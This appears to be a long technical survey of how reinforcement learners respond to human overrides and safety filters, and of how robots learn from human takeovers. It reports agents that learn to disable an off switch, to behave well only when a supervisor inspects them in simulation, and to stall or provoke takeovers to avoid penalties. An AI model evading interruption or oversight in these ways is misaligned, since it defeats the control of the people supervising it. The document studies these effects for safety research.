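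Agents that observe everyone's actions meet this definition if they use Q-learning, but agents that observe only their own actions do not, even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Overrides push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. Suppose the second agent already prefers 1 but picks at random with probability $\varepsilon$. When the first agent chooses 0, it earns the reward with probability $\varepsilon/2$ without overrides and $(\varepsilon/2)(1-\theta)$ with them. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\theta$ is 0.9, the probability falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the first agent attributes the drop to its own choice.

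The remedy is to signal at every step whether anyone has overridden any of the agents, and to delete the steps where someone has. This avoids the bias that comes from deleting whole trips. In the paper's model, an override depends on the situation before a step, not on how the step turns out, so the remaining steps still correctly show what each action leads to. Also deleting the steps that led to an override would bring the bias back.

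### The objective matters more than the label

Safe Sarsa ignores overrides although it is on-policy, so the label can't be what decides an agent's response. Langlois and Everitt explain what does, using a model they call the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one function to the usual description of states, actions and rewards:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the machine executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual policy*, and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case. Because $\mathcal{P}_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed. It covers changes that nobody intended too, such as a worn motor.

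Several definitions of an algorithm's objective lead to the same policy when the machine always executes the agent's choice, but to different policies once something modifies the actions.

Some algorithms simply look for the policy that collects the most reward. *Evolution strategies*, for example, try many variants of a policy and move towards those that score well. Overrides affect the scores, so these algorithms adapt to overrides in any way that increases reward.

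Q-learning looks for estimates that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=\mathcal{R}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The function $\mathcal{P}_A$ doesn't appear in this equation, so its solution is the same with or without overrides.

Sarsa's equation replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a')$. In *Virtual Sarsa*, which works like Safe Sarsa, $a'$ comes from the agent's policy, and the solution is the same as Q-learning's. In *Empirical Sarsa*, $a'$ is the executed action, so the agent accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the present step. It can learn to avoid places where a supervisor will be able to override it, but it has no reason to make its present action look harmless.

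Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but they respond to overrides in three different ways. So a designer has to look at the equation a learner is solving to predict how it will respond.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) later questioned part of the method behind this analysis in *Discovering Agents*. Langlois and Everitt use cause-and-effect diagrams to classify the ways an agent might avoid an override. Kenton and colleagues show that people can read the same diagram differently and reach opposite conclusions about an agent's incentives, and they list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications this puts in doubt. The criticism doesn't affect the proofs about which policy each algorithm converges to, because those proofs don't use the diagrams.

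### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small tests that call for opposite responses. In each, an agent moves around a grid, loses a point per step and earns 50 points at a goal.

In the off-switch test, the route to the goal passes through a tile where, half the time, the agent is stopped until the episode ends. The interruption represents a supervisor stopping the robot to protect other workers. The agent can take a short detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing it earns more reward on average, but a safely interruptible agent should not press it.

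In the whisky test, a flask stands on the way to the gold. Drinking it earns 5 points, but from then on 90% of the agent's moves are random. The agent should walk around the flask, because the randomness is a real handicap and there is no supervisor whose overrides it needs to accommodate.

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
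|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |
| Desired behaviour | No | No |

Each algorithm gets one test right and the other wrong because both pose the same problem. The machine doesn't always do what the policy chose, and an algorithm either accounts for that in both tests or in neither. The results match the theory, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies in the off-switch test, probably because the learning rate was fixed. In another test, where a supervisor checked each policy in a simulation, evolution strategies learned to behave well only in the simulation.

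### Which action to log

A designer can get both tests right by choosing which action to record. Suppose the agent on the interruption tile proposes to move left, and the override sends it up into a wall, so it stays where it is. A log of the executed action contains "up, no movement", which is true of the wall. If the log instead contains the intended action, "left, no movement", even Q-learning learns that the corridor is often blocked, and so that disabling the interruption is worth a detour. Rainbow, the off-policy learner used by Leike and colleagues, ignored the interruptions only after they changed its code to learn from the executed action.

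In the whisky example, the intended action is the right one to log. With Q-learning, the agent then learns that after a drink, choosing to move towards the gold usually doesn't move it there, so it avoids the flask. Logging the intended action in effect makes the override part of the environment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this as a new rule in which an action has its normal consequences if it is safe, and the consequences of whatever replaces it if it is not.

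A real robot may have both a supervisor and a worn motor. If it logged the command after the supervisor replaced it but before the motor carried it out, Q-learning would ignore the supervisor and still adapt to the motor. However, Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can treat an override as part of the environment only if it depends solely on the state and the chosen action. This condition excludes overrides by a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

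The choice of log also isn't enough if the learner's target contains later overrides. Many deep learners use *n-step returns*, which add up several actual rewards before switching to an estimate. With two steps, the target is

$$r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+2},a').$$

The second reward depends on the second action, which a person may have forced. In the two-state example, an override makes this target $1+0.5\times 0+0.25\times 2=1.5$, as with Sarsa. Leike and colleagues saw this effect in the whisky test, where Rainbow with three-step returns quickly learned to avoid the flask, so they ran their tests with one-step returns.

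### Deep and policy-gradient learners

The proofs apply to agents that keep a table of values for a finite number of states. Robots that see through cameras use neural networks instead, and many learn by a *policy gradient*, which directly raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether such learners can easily be made safely interruptible.

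Two early results suggest that policy-gradient learners don't ignore overrides by default. In the off-switch test, A2C learned to press the button. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, in a simple game with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the machine tends to execute the actions that the policy makes least likely. Q-learning ignored this reversal and averaged −0.46, while evolution strategies exploited it and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE did neither and averaged −0.54, the worst result. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work.

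Most of the relevant work from 2025 and 2026 concerns *safety filters*, programs that check each proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe. A filter does automatically what a supervisor does by hand, but its designers often intend to leave it on permanently, so they have less reason to make the agent ignore it.

*FAITH* (2026), a clear example, uses PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, to adjust the probability of the proposed actions according to the rewards received after filtering. The policy adapts to the filter, as intended.

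Other designs look more like Q-learning but still account for future overrides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this practice and stores both the proposed and the executed action. But when it computes the target, it passes the next action through the filter as well:

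$$y_t = r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\,\Pi(a_{t+1})\big)+\dots,$$

where $\Pi$ is the filter and the dots stand for a term that rewards variety in the policy's actions. That makes it a relative of Empirical Sarsa. The critic has the right action for the present step but values the future as if the filter will always be there.

The method closest to ignoring overrides comes from Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They trained simulated drones with PPO while various automatic supervisors took over for short periods. PPO normally changes the probability of an action according to its *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better the action did than the critic expected. During an override, the outcome isn't due to the action that the policy proposed, so they set its advantage to zero:

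$$\tilde{A}_t=\begin{cases}\hat{A}_t & \text{if the agent is in control,}\\ 0 & \text{if a supervisor is in control.}\end{cases}$$

Masking keeps the policy from being updated on the supervisor's actions, but it doesn't make the agent safely interruptible. The critic still learns from what happens during overrides, and its values affect the updates for the agent's own earlier actions. In the two-state example, masking removes the update for the forced $b$, but the agent's free choice of $a$ one step earlier still gets a lower advantage because of what followed, so the agent can still learn to avoid the second state. To ignore overrides as Virtual Sarsa does, a policy-gradient learner would need a critic that estimates the value of the agent's own policy without the supervisor. Neither *FAITH* nor Conrad and colleagues' method trains such a critic.

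Their experiments also revealed a problem unrelated to learning incentives. The drone's policy uses a memory to track other aircraft that its sensors see only intermittently. During an override, the memory keeps updating while the drone flies manoeuvres that the policy didn't choose. After the handback, the policy acts on this altered memory and is more likely to collide. Conrad and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the policy two more inputs, its own previous proposal and a flag that shows whether a supervisor replaced it. The best of their three designs had 74% fewer collisions after overrides than a standard policy with memory, and flew as well as before when nobody intervened. The simulation was simple, with one drone flying at constant speed in a flat plane, but it shows that a policy can need information about an override to work properly afterwards.

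### What ignoring overrides costs

An agent that ignores overrides repeats the behaviour that caused them. The warehouse robot keeps going outside, and someone has to carry it back from half of its trips for as long as it works there. Each rescue also depends on the supervisor's attention, which declines over time.

Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in this persistence, because an agent that openly repeats the same mistake makes a flawed reward easy to notice. An agent that adapts to its supervisor may hide the flaw.

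The other problem arises when the supervisor leaves. In theory, a safely interruptible agent eventually needs no supervisor, because it learns the best policy for the task. But to learn that driving off the road is bad, Q-learning needs a reward that penalises it and enough experience of the consequences. A good supervisor prevents that experience, so the agent's estimates for dangerous states remain guesses, and the update rule does not make them cautious.

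Learners that adapt to their supervisor have a similar problem for a different reason. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied filters that replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the filter limits a robot to two metres per second, proposals of three, five and ten metres per second all lead to the same movement and reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer three to ten. The researchers call this *action aliasing*. A policy can do well in training while still proposing ten metres per second, and the danger shows only when someone removes the filter. A common remedy is to penalise the agent in proportion to how much the filter changed its action, so the agent no longer ignores the override.

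*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tries to prepare agents for the filter's removal. Filtered training rarely takes agents into dangerous states, so the method generates such states, with agents close to walls or to one another and moving towards them. It runs the filter on each state and trains the policy to copy the filter's actions. No robot has to execute a dangerous action. The method works because the filter is a program that can label a new batch of states at every update, which a human supervisor could not do.

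## Learning from what the person did after taking over

An agent that ignores overrides often discards their most useful part, the actions of someone who knew how to fix the problem. The obvious alternative is to copy those actions. Each takeover provides a few seconds of states labelled with a person's actions, without extra work.

### Why copying demonstrations lets errors compound

In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation, a person performs the task several times, with no takeovers, while the robot records each state and the person's action in it. A learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The recordings contain only states that a competent person gets into. When the robot makes a small error, it enters a slightly unfamiliar state, where another error is more likely.

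Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and suppose that the robot's action differs from the person's with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the person visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the total expected cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi_h$ is the person's policy, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_h)+T^2\epsilon.$$

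One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the first error can happen, and the other is the number of later steps that error can spoil.

A robot arm that makes ten decisions a second in a 20-second task has $T=200$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the bound allows an extra penalty of 40. If the arm never recovers from its first error and incurs a penalty of 1 for every step from then on, it spends about 19 steps off course on average. For a task twice as long, the average is about 71 steps, almost four times as many.

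### Labelling the states the robot visits

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works in rounds:

1. The person demonstrates the task, and the algorithm fits a first policy.
2. The robot attempts the task with that policy, and the person labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
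3. The algorithm adds the new labels to all the earlier data, fits a new policy to the whole set and goes back to step 2.

The robot's own errors now determine which states the person labels. If the arm tends to drift left, the data soon contain many states on the left, each with the action that brings the arm back. The bound improves to

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_h)+u\,T\epsilon+\text{a constant},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the robot visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the person acts from then on. If the person can undo any error of the arm within five steps, $u$ is 5 and the middle term is $5\times200\times0.001=1$, compared with 40 before.

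The improvement depends on errors being reversible. If the arm can make an error nobody can undo, such as knocking the mug off the table, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 40. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that a better proof wouldn't remove this problem, because in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the task's length even if the learner can ask the expert about the states it visits. The two error rates also aren't directly comparable, because the robot visits messier states than the person does and may find it harder to copy the right action there.

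### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger asks people to say what they would do at each moment while the robot does something else, which is unnatural. In a common variant, control switches at random between the person and the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people steer well only when they can feel the effect of their steering, and that random switching feels like a delay in the controls and can make them overcorrect.

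In human-gated DAgger, the robot acts until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over, brings the robot back to safety and returns control. The algorithm adds only the person's actions during the takeover to the training data. Most later papers on learning from takeovers build on this design or compare their methods with it.

The original test was a driving task on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human actions, and then trained for five more rounds, each adding about 2,000 actions. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in its later rounds, when the person had the least control, which fits the argument about delay but doesn't prove it.

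Kelly and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a real car, with a simulated road and simulated obstacles. Over roughly a kilometre of driving per method, behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The researchers treated these results only as a sign that HG-DAgger deserved more testing, since a difference of one collision could be luck.

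HG-DAgger gets better labels than DAgger, but not for every state. In DAgger, an expert gives the right action for every state, including the one where the car starts to drift. HG-DAgger has no label for that state because the person hasn't taken over yet. Kelly and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tasks where people can quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react.

### Recovery without prevention

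The main weakness of learning from corrections, caused by the missing labels, is that the agent learns how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it.

In the mug example, the arm's quick grasp misses half the time, and the supervisor then needs two steps to grasp the mug. Suppose that the arm copies this recovery well enough to succeed in 70% of its attempts. With the same invented numbers as before, the quick grasp is now worth

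$$0.5\times10+0.5\times0.7\times8.1\approx7.8.$$

That is much better than the original 5, but lining up first is worth 9. The arm can't learn to line up from these corrections, because the supervisor never does so after a miss. It still needs a rescue in 15% of attempts. More corrections would improve the recovery, and a perfect recovery would make up for the misses in this example, but not if a miss could break the mug.

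The problem is worse when people take over late. A correction that starts at the first sign of drift teaches the agent to prevent mistakes. But the recordings of real supervisors showed that people tend to wait until progress has stalled or reversed, and that their corrections are often far from optimal. A method that copies these corrections needs to handle both the late timing and the poor quality.

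### Giving some actions more weight than others

One family of methods still copies recorded actions but gives each one a weight:

$$L(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(\pi(s_i),a_i\big).$$

$\ell$ measures the difference between the policy's action and the recorded action $a_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that difference. If the log contains the robot's own actions and every weight is 1, the robot also learns to repeat the mistakes that led to takeovers. Intervention-weighted regression, an early method of this type, gives corrections more weight than the rest of the log. Sirius, a later method, sets its weights to approximate how people judge each part of the log, treating demonstrations and corrections as good data and the steps just before a takeover as bad data.

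More recent methods estimate the quality of each action from what happened next. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a map of all the recorded episodes by linking states that followed one another and states from different episodes that look alike from three cameras. A shortest-path search then gives the number of steps from each state to a successful finish. A one-second stretch of movement gets a weight between 1 and 1.5 if it brought the robot closer to success, and 0 if it made no progress or slipped back too far on the way.

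They tested the method on four assembly tasks. One was inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, which the starting policy never managed. After two rounds of collecting data and retraining, the weighted policy succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 17% for a policy that copied everything equally. After three rounds, the figures were 92% and 63%. The weighting rule doesn't refer to takeovers, but the map still picked out the robot's mistakes. On another task, the average weight of the steps just before a takeover was only 0.42 times that of normal steps.

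Training a robot to copy corrections and demonstrations with equal weight can make it worse. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put objects into a pencil pouch, a paper bag and a snack bag. They used a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After training on demonstrations, it succeeded in 36% of attempts with the pouch, 44% with the paper bag and 12% with the snack bag. Further training on an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections lowered the success rate for the pouch and the snack bag. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the mix containing too many of the unusual states that follow a mistake.

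Their own method trains the robot to estimate the probability of success and the number of steps left. It gives more weight to actions that raise the estimated probability when success is in doubt, or that reduce the estimated number of steps left when success is likely. With the same amount of new data as the copying method, this raised success rates to 60%, 78% and 22%. Several more rounds raised them to 92%, 88% and 38%.

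Fang and colleagues also apply an episode's outcome only to what the robot does after the person last hands back control. If a person rescues the robot and the episode succeeds, crediting every step would reinforce the mistake that made the rescue necessary, while blaming every step when the episode fails anyway would penalise a good correction. The experiments don't show how much this rule contributes, because the comparison that comes closest to testing it also changes how the weights are calculated.

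Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses labels instead of weights to train its model π*0.6 (2025). A critic estimates whether each recorded action was better than expected, and the model receives the resulting label as extra text while it learns to reproduce the action. In actual use, the model always receives the "good" label, so it can learn from bad actions without adopting them. The company labels every human correction as good, regardless of the critic's estimate.

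That exception is reasonable if the operators are skilled, but in the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, many human actions were no better than the robot's proposals. Fang and colleagues also object that the training method doesn't explicitly separate the human and robot parts of an episode when it assigns credit. They compared their own method with a simplified version of π*0.6 that omits the text labels, so their results don't show how π*0.6 itself would have done.

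A low weight has a limited effect. Even a weight of 0 only stops the robot from training on its mistake, and doesn't teach it what to do instead. If no recording shows a better action in the same situation, the policy may keep making the mistake because it has already learned to.

### Copying people only where they are consistent

Noisy corrections cause a different problem, because a robot that copies them faithfully can't outperform its supervisor. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that people's skill varies within a single task. When operators hung a decorative knot on a hook, they all picked it up similarly, but their movements differed widely when they tried to get the loop over the hook.

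Their method, SiLRI, therefore varies how closely the robot has to follow the person. It fits a model of the person's actions, with a mean $\pi_h(s)$ and a spread $\sigma_h(s)$ for each state, and trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible while staying within a band:

$$\lVert \pi(s)-\pi_h(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_h(s).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the band's overall width. The band is narrow where people act consistently, so the robot mostly copies them there. The more they differ, the wider the band is and the more the robot relies on what its critic has learned from success and failure. In practice, a separate network sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards the human action in each state. The pull grows while the policy is outside the band and fades once it is inside.

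Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with HG-DAgger and two reinforcement learning methods, ConRFT and HIL-SERL, on eight tasks with real robot arms. HG-DAgger was noticeably better for the first ten minutes, which shows that copying can get a robot started quickly. But on the knot task, its success rate later dropped to 40% as poor corrections accumulated, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour. SiLRI also took at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach 90% success. The version of their paper, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, covers nine tasks and reports the same minimum speed-up.

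Another test shows how narrow copied skills can be. The robots had learned to close a bin, and the researchers moved the bin just as the gripper approached the lid. HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 93% to 7% (from 14 of 15 trials to 1), while SiLRI's fell only from 100% to 93%.

SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of quality, but consistent operators can still be wrong. If they all share a bad habit, the band is narrow and keeps the robot close to that habit. People can also be inconsistent for good reasons, such as when grasping an object from the left works as well as from the right. The average of the two grasps may then be useless, although the wide band at least lets the robot depart from it.

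### Treating the correction as the better of two actions

A takeover gives two actions for the same state, the one the robot proposed and the one the person chose. Preference methods learn by comparing the two, assuming only that the person's action was better than the robot's, not that it was right.

Proxy value propagation trains the critic to assign a high value to the human action and a low value to the rejected one. The usual updates then spread these values to other states. Predictive preference learning, a method from 2025, extends the comparison forward in time. It predicts where the robot would have gone without the takeover and assumes that the person would have preferred the same correction there. This covers dangerous states that the robot never reached because the person stepped in. The method doesn't add labels for the steps before the takeover, where the trouble began.

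Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, apply the comparison directly to the policy. Let $a$ be the policy's current action, $a_h$ the person's action and $a_r$ the action that the person rejected. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, training reduces

$$w(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a_h\rVert-\lVert a-a_r\rVert\big),$$

which moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The strength $w(s)$ depends on the critic. It is high where the critic values the human action more than the policy's present action, and it falls as the policy catches up. In states where nobody has intervened, training pushes it towards zero.

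Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm on three tasks with OHP-RL and five other methods, and then measured success without human help:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Proxy value propagation, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

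HACO learns from takeovers without using the task's reward, and its results suggest that comparisons alone are not enough. OHP-RL without its reinforcement learning part also did poorly, scoring 34% on the bell task. The full version of OHP-RL has its clearest advantage on the ball task, but its lead over SiLRI on the sandbag task is too small to mean much.

In the more informative test, people only pulled the arm away from danger, without advancing the task, whereas normally they moved it back to a point near the right path. SiLRI's success rate on the sandbag task fell from 66% to 30%, but OHP-RL's fell only from 68% to 52%. That fits the difference in the two methods' assumptions. A retreat is a poor example to copy, though it can still be better than what the robot was about to do. People may also retreat consistently, which would make SiLRI follow the example more closely.

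Letting the strength vary also seems to matter. Its average after training was close to 0.5, but when Mo and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 everywhere, success on the bell task dropped from 100% to 76%. The method's weak point is the critic that sets the strength. Early in training, the critic has few successes to learn from, so it has little basis for comparing the person's choice with the robot's.

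### Correcting for late takeovers

None of these methods uses the length of the delay before a takeover. A simple way to shorten that delay is to tell supervisors when to take over. Zhao and colleagues asked theirs to let the robot fail after a serious deviation. If it deviated twice in the same place, the supervisors were to take over on the next attempt, at the earliest point where it had gone wrong. The correction then starts while the error can still be prevented, but supervisors can follow this rule only if failures are safe and they remember where each one began.

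Zhu and colleagues found in experiments that copying works less well as delays get longer. After each takeover, they instead ask the person to rate how late it was on a scale of 1 to 4. A 1 means that the car had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means that it had crashed or could no longer avoid crashing. They use the rating as a proxy for the person's tolerance at that moment.

The ratings make it possible to compare stretches of driving. Suppose that stretch $A$ ended in a takeover, and that nobody intervened in stretch $B$ although the person's tolerance was the same or lower. The errors in $A$ must then add up to more than those in $B$. From many such pairs, the method fits a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action, so that the probability of $A$ being worse is

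$$P(A\text{ worse than }B)=\frac{e^{C_A}}{e^{C_A}+e^{C_B}},$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the total costs of the two stretches. No one has to say which step caused the takeover. Actions that often appear in bad stretches and rarely in good ones end up with high costs.

The policy then copies the person during corrections and also minimises $c(s,\pi(s))$ in every recorded state, including those before the takeover. This second term trains the policy to act differently before things go wrong, which the corrections alone do not do.

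Real people supervised simulated cars in three traffic scenes. The table shows how often each trained policy crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 34% | 24% | 40% |

EIL, an older method, marks the steps in a fixed window before each takeover as bad and rewards states that don't lead to a takeover. When people take over late, a short window misses many of the bad steps, but a long window also includes good ones. On the highway, EIL produced the fastest cars, but all of them ended their runs early.

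The highway result is by far the strongest, partly because it drew on more than 2,200 takeovers, the most of any experiment. It also depended on accurate ratings. When the researchers replaced people's ratings with the tolerance they had asked those people to aim for, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Some of the benefit came from extra runs without a supervisor, which the method can use because it automatically rates each crash as a 4. Without those runs, the failure rate was 50%, still well below HG-DAgger's 85%.

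### What copying does to the two incentives

Pure imitation attaches no reward or penalty to an override. The training loss depends only on how closely the policy matches the recorded human actions, so two policies that match them equally well get the same loss, even if one leads to twice as many takeovers. This training gives a robot arm no reason to hide a miss from its supervisor, or to miss on purpose so that the supervisor will finish the job.

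An agent that learns only from what the person did after taking over also isn't trained to need less help. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the extreme example of a car learning to drive along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. An algorithm that counts only disagreements with the expert may therefore select a policy that drives off the cliff, because its score doesn't penalize the fall.

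Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to score each action by how badly things would go if the expert took over afterwards. Driving off the cliff then gets a suitably bad score. But this score has the same flaw as the value of 9.05 for the mug arm's quick grasp, because both are calculated as if an expert will deal with the consequences. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a safe road and a shorter, narrow one between two cliffs. Only the expert can drive the narrow road, but the learner takes it because its score is based on the expert driving from there on.

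Methods that combine copying with other signals restore some of the incentives that pure copying lacks. SiLRI and OHP-RL train critics on episodes that include human help, so their incentives, like HIL-SERL's, depend partly on the value the critic assigns to a rescue. Zhu and colleagues' cost function penalises the kind of behaviour that came before takeovers, which gives the car an incentive to avoid takeovers. Their highway cars became safer, and slightly slower than HG-DAgger's. *RLIF* (2023) goes further and uses the takeover itself as the reward signal.

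With pure imitation, the more likely outcome is a robot that keeps needing human help. Zhao and colleagues found that taking over at every minor mistake made their policies too reliant on human assistance, so they told their operators to hold back. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot finished it without help.

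## Learning from the fact that the person took over

Training a robot only to copy corrections does not reward it for needing fewer of them. But the decision to take over is itself evidence that the robot was going wrong, and a learner can use it even when the correction was clumsy or there was none. People can often see that a robot is making a mistake without being able to do the task well themselves. Several methods penalise the agent when someone takes over, so that it learns to avoid whatever made them step in.

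### Distance driven before a takeover

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane. The car had one forward-facing camera and practised on a 250-metre private road at up to 10 kilometres an hour. Its reward at each step was its forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over. The value of a state was therefore roughly the expected distance the car would travel before the next takeover.

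This design has no explicit penalty. A takeover costs the car the reward it would have earned by driving on. With the researchers' discount of 0.9 and a steady reward of $v$ per step, that loss is

$$v+0.9\,v+0.9^2\,v+\dots=\frac{v}{1-0.9}=10v,$$

or ten steps' worth of driving. An error that leads to a takeover 22 steps later costs only about a tenth as much, so the car has little reason to correct mistakes with slow consequences.

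The best version drove the whole road without a takeover after 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 takeovers on the same road. The signal was therefore strong enough to learn from, though the test covered only one short, quiet road.

Drivers also took over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, usually because someone else wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues added an "undo" command for these cases, which deleted the episode and restored the earlier policy. Like deleting the warehouse robot's rainy trips, this removes a type of situation from the data. The gap matters little if the car only has to follow an empty lane, but a car trained this way would have almost no experience of traffic.

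The researchers foresaw two other problems. A car rewarded for avoiding takeovers may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, which means crossing oncoming traffic. And as the car improves, takeovers become rarer, so it has less to learn from.

### Treating silence as approval

Once takeovers are rare, most of the data is uninterrupted driving. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use this data too. They assume that the supervisor leaves the robot alone while its behaviour seems good enough and takes over as soon as it doesn't.

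Their method, EIL, learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each action, and the robot picks the action with the lowest cost. Training pushes the costs towards three conditions, where $B$ is a fixed threshold:

- $Q(s,a)\le B$ for steps that nobody interrupted.
- $Q(s,a)>B$ for the robot's last few steps before a takeover.
- $Q(s,a_h)<Q(s,a')$ during a takeover, where $a_h$ is the person's action and $a'$ is any other.

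The last condition alone amounts to copying the correction. Spencer and colleagues prove that their learning guarantee also holds without it, so the method can work with only an emergency stop button.

The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to get round a sharp right turn under human supervision. HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps, compared with 1,120 for EIL. But HG-DAgger's car weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217. EIL's car scored 0.0135, close to the human driver's 0.0114. The researchers think this is because HG-DAgger's training data contained mostly abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor did not interrupt.

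EIL's car also drove closer to obstacles than the human driver did, averaging 0.40 metres compared with 0.68. The method rewards driving that the supervisor will tolerate, which can be worse than the supervisor's own driving.

How much the supervisor tolerates also affects learning. In simulation, a very strict supervisor did more work and kept the car from making useful mistakes, while a very lax one gave it too little to learn from. A supervisor that judged similar-looking states inconsistently limited how well both EIL and HG-DAgger could perform.

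Treating silence as approval also requires a supervisor who is watching, which the Uber operator in Tempe was not.

### Charging the agent for each takeover

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, charge the agent for takeovers explicitly. Their method, HACO, has no task reward. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\big].$$

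Here $Q$ stands in for the task's value and is trained to be high for the person's actions and low for the agent actions they replaced. The term $\mathcal{H}$ rewards variety in the agent's actions, and $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the expected total penalty for future takeovers.

The charge depends on how much the car's action $a$ differed from the person's action $a_h$:

$$C=1-\frac{a\cdot a_h}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

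The penalty is 0 if the driver's and the car's actions point in the same direction, such as braking while steering left, and 2 if they are opposite. It applies only to the first step of a takeover. The formula allows for slow human reactions, because the penalty is close to 0 if the car is already correcting itself when the driver takes over.

In a test of HACO, one person supervised a simulated car for about 50 minutes and controlled it for 28% of the 30,000 training steps. The trained car then drove new roads without a supervisor and reached its destination 83% of the time. The best conventional reinforcement learning method reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,800 collisions during training, compared with about 30 for HACO. The HACO car drove slowly and yielded often, probably because the supervisor usually rescued it by slowing down.

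When Li and colleagues replaced the graded penalty with a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point and never reached a destination. They attribute this to timing, because a late takeover penalizes the car for whatever it is doing at that moment, even if that is right. Staying still is an easy way to avoid a penalty that so many kinds of driving can trigger. When they removed the penalty, the car instead headed for the edge of the road and made the person take over. They ran each test only once, but a drop in the success rate from 83% to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

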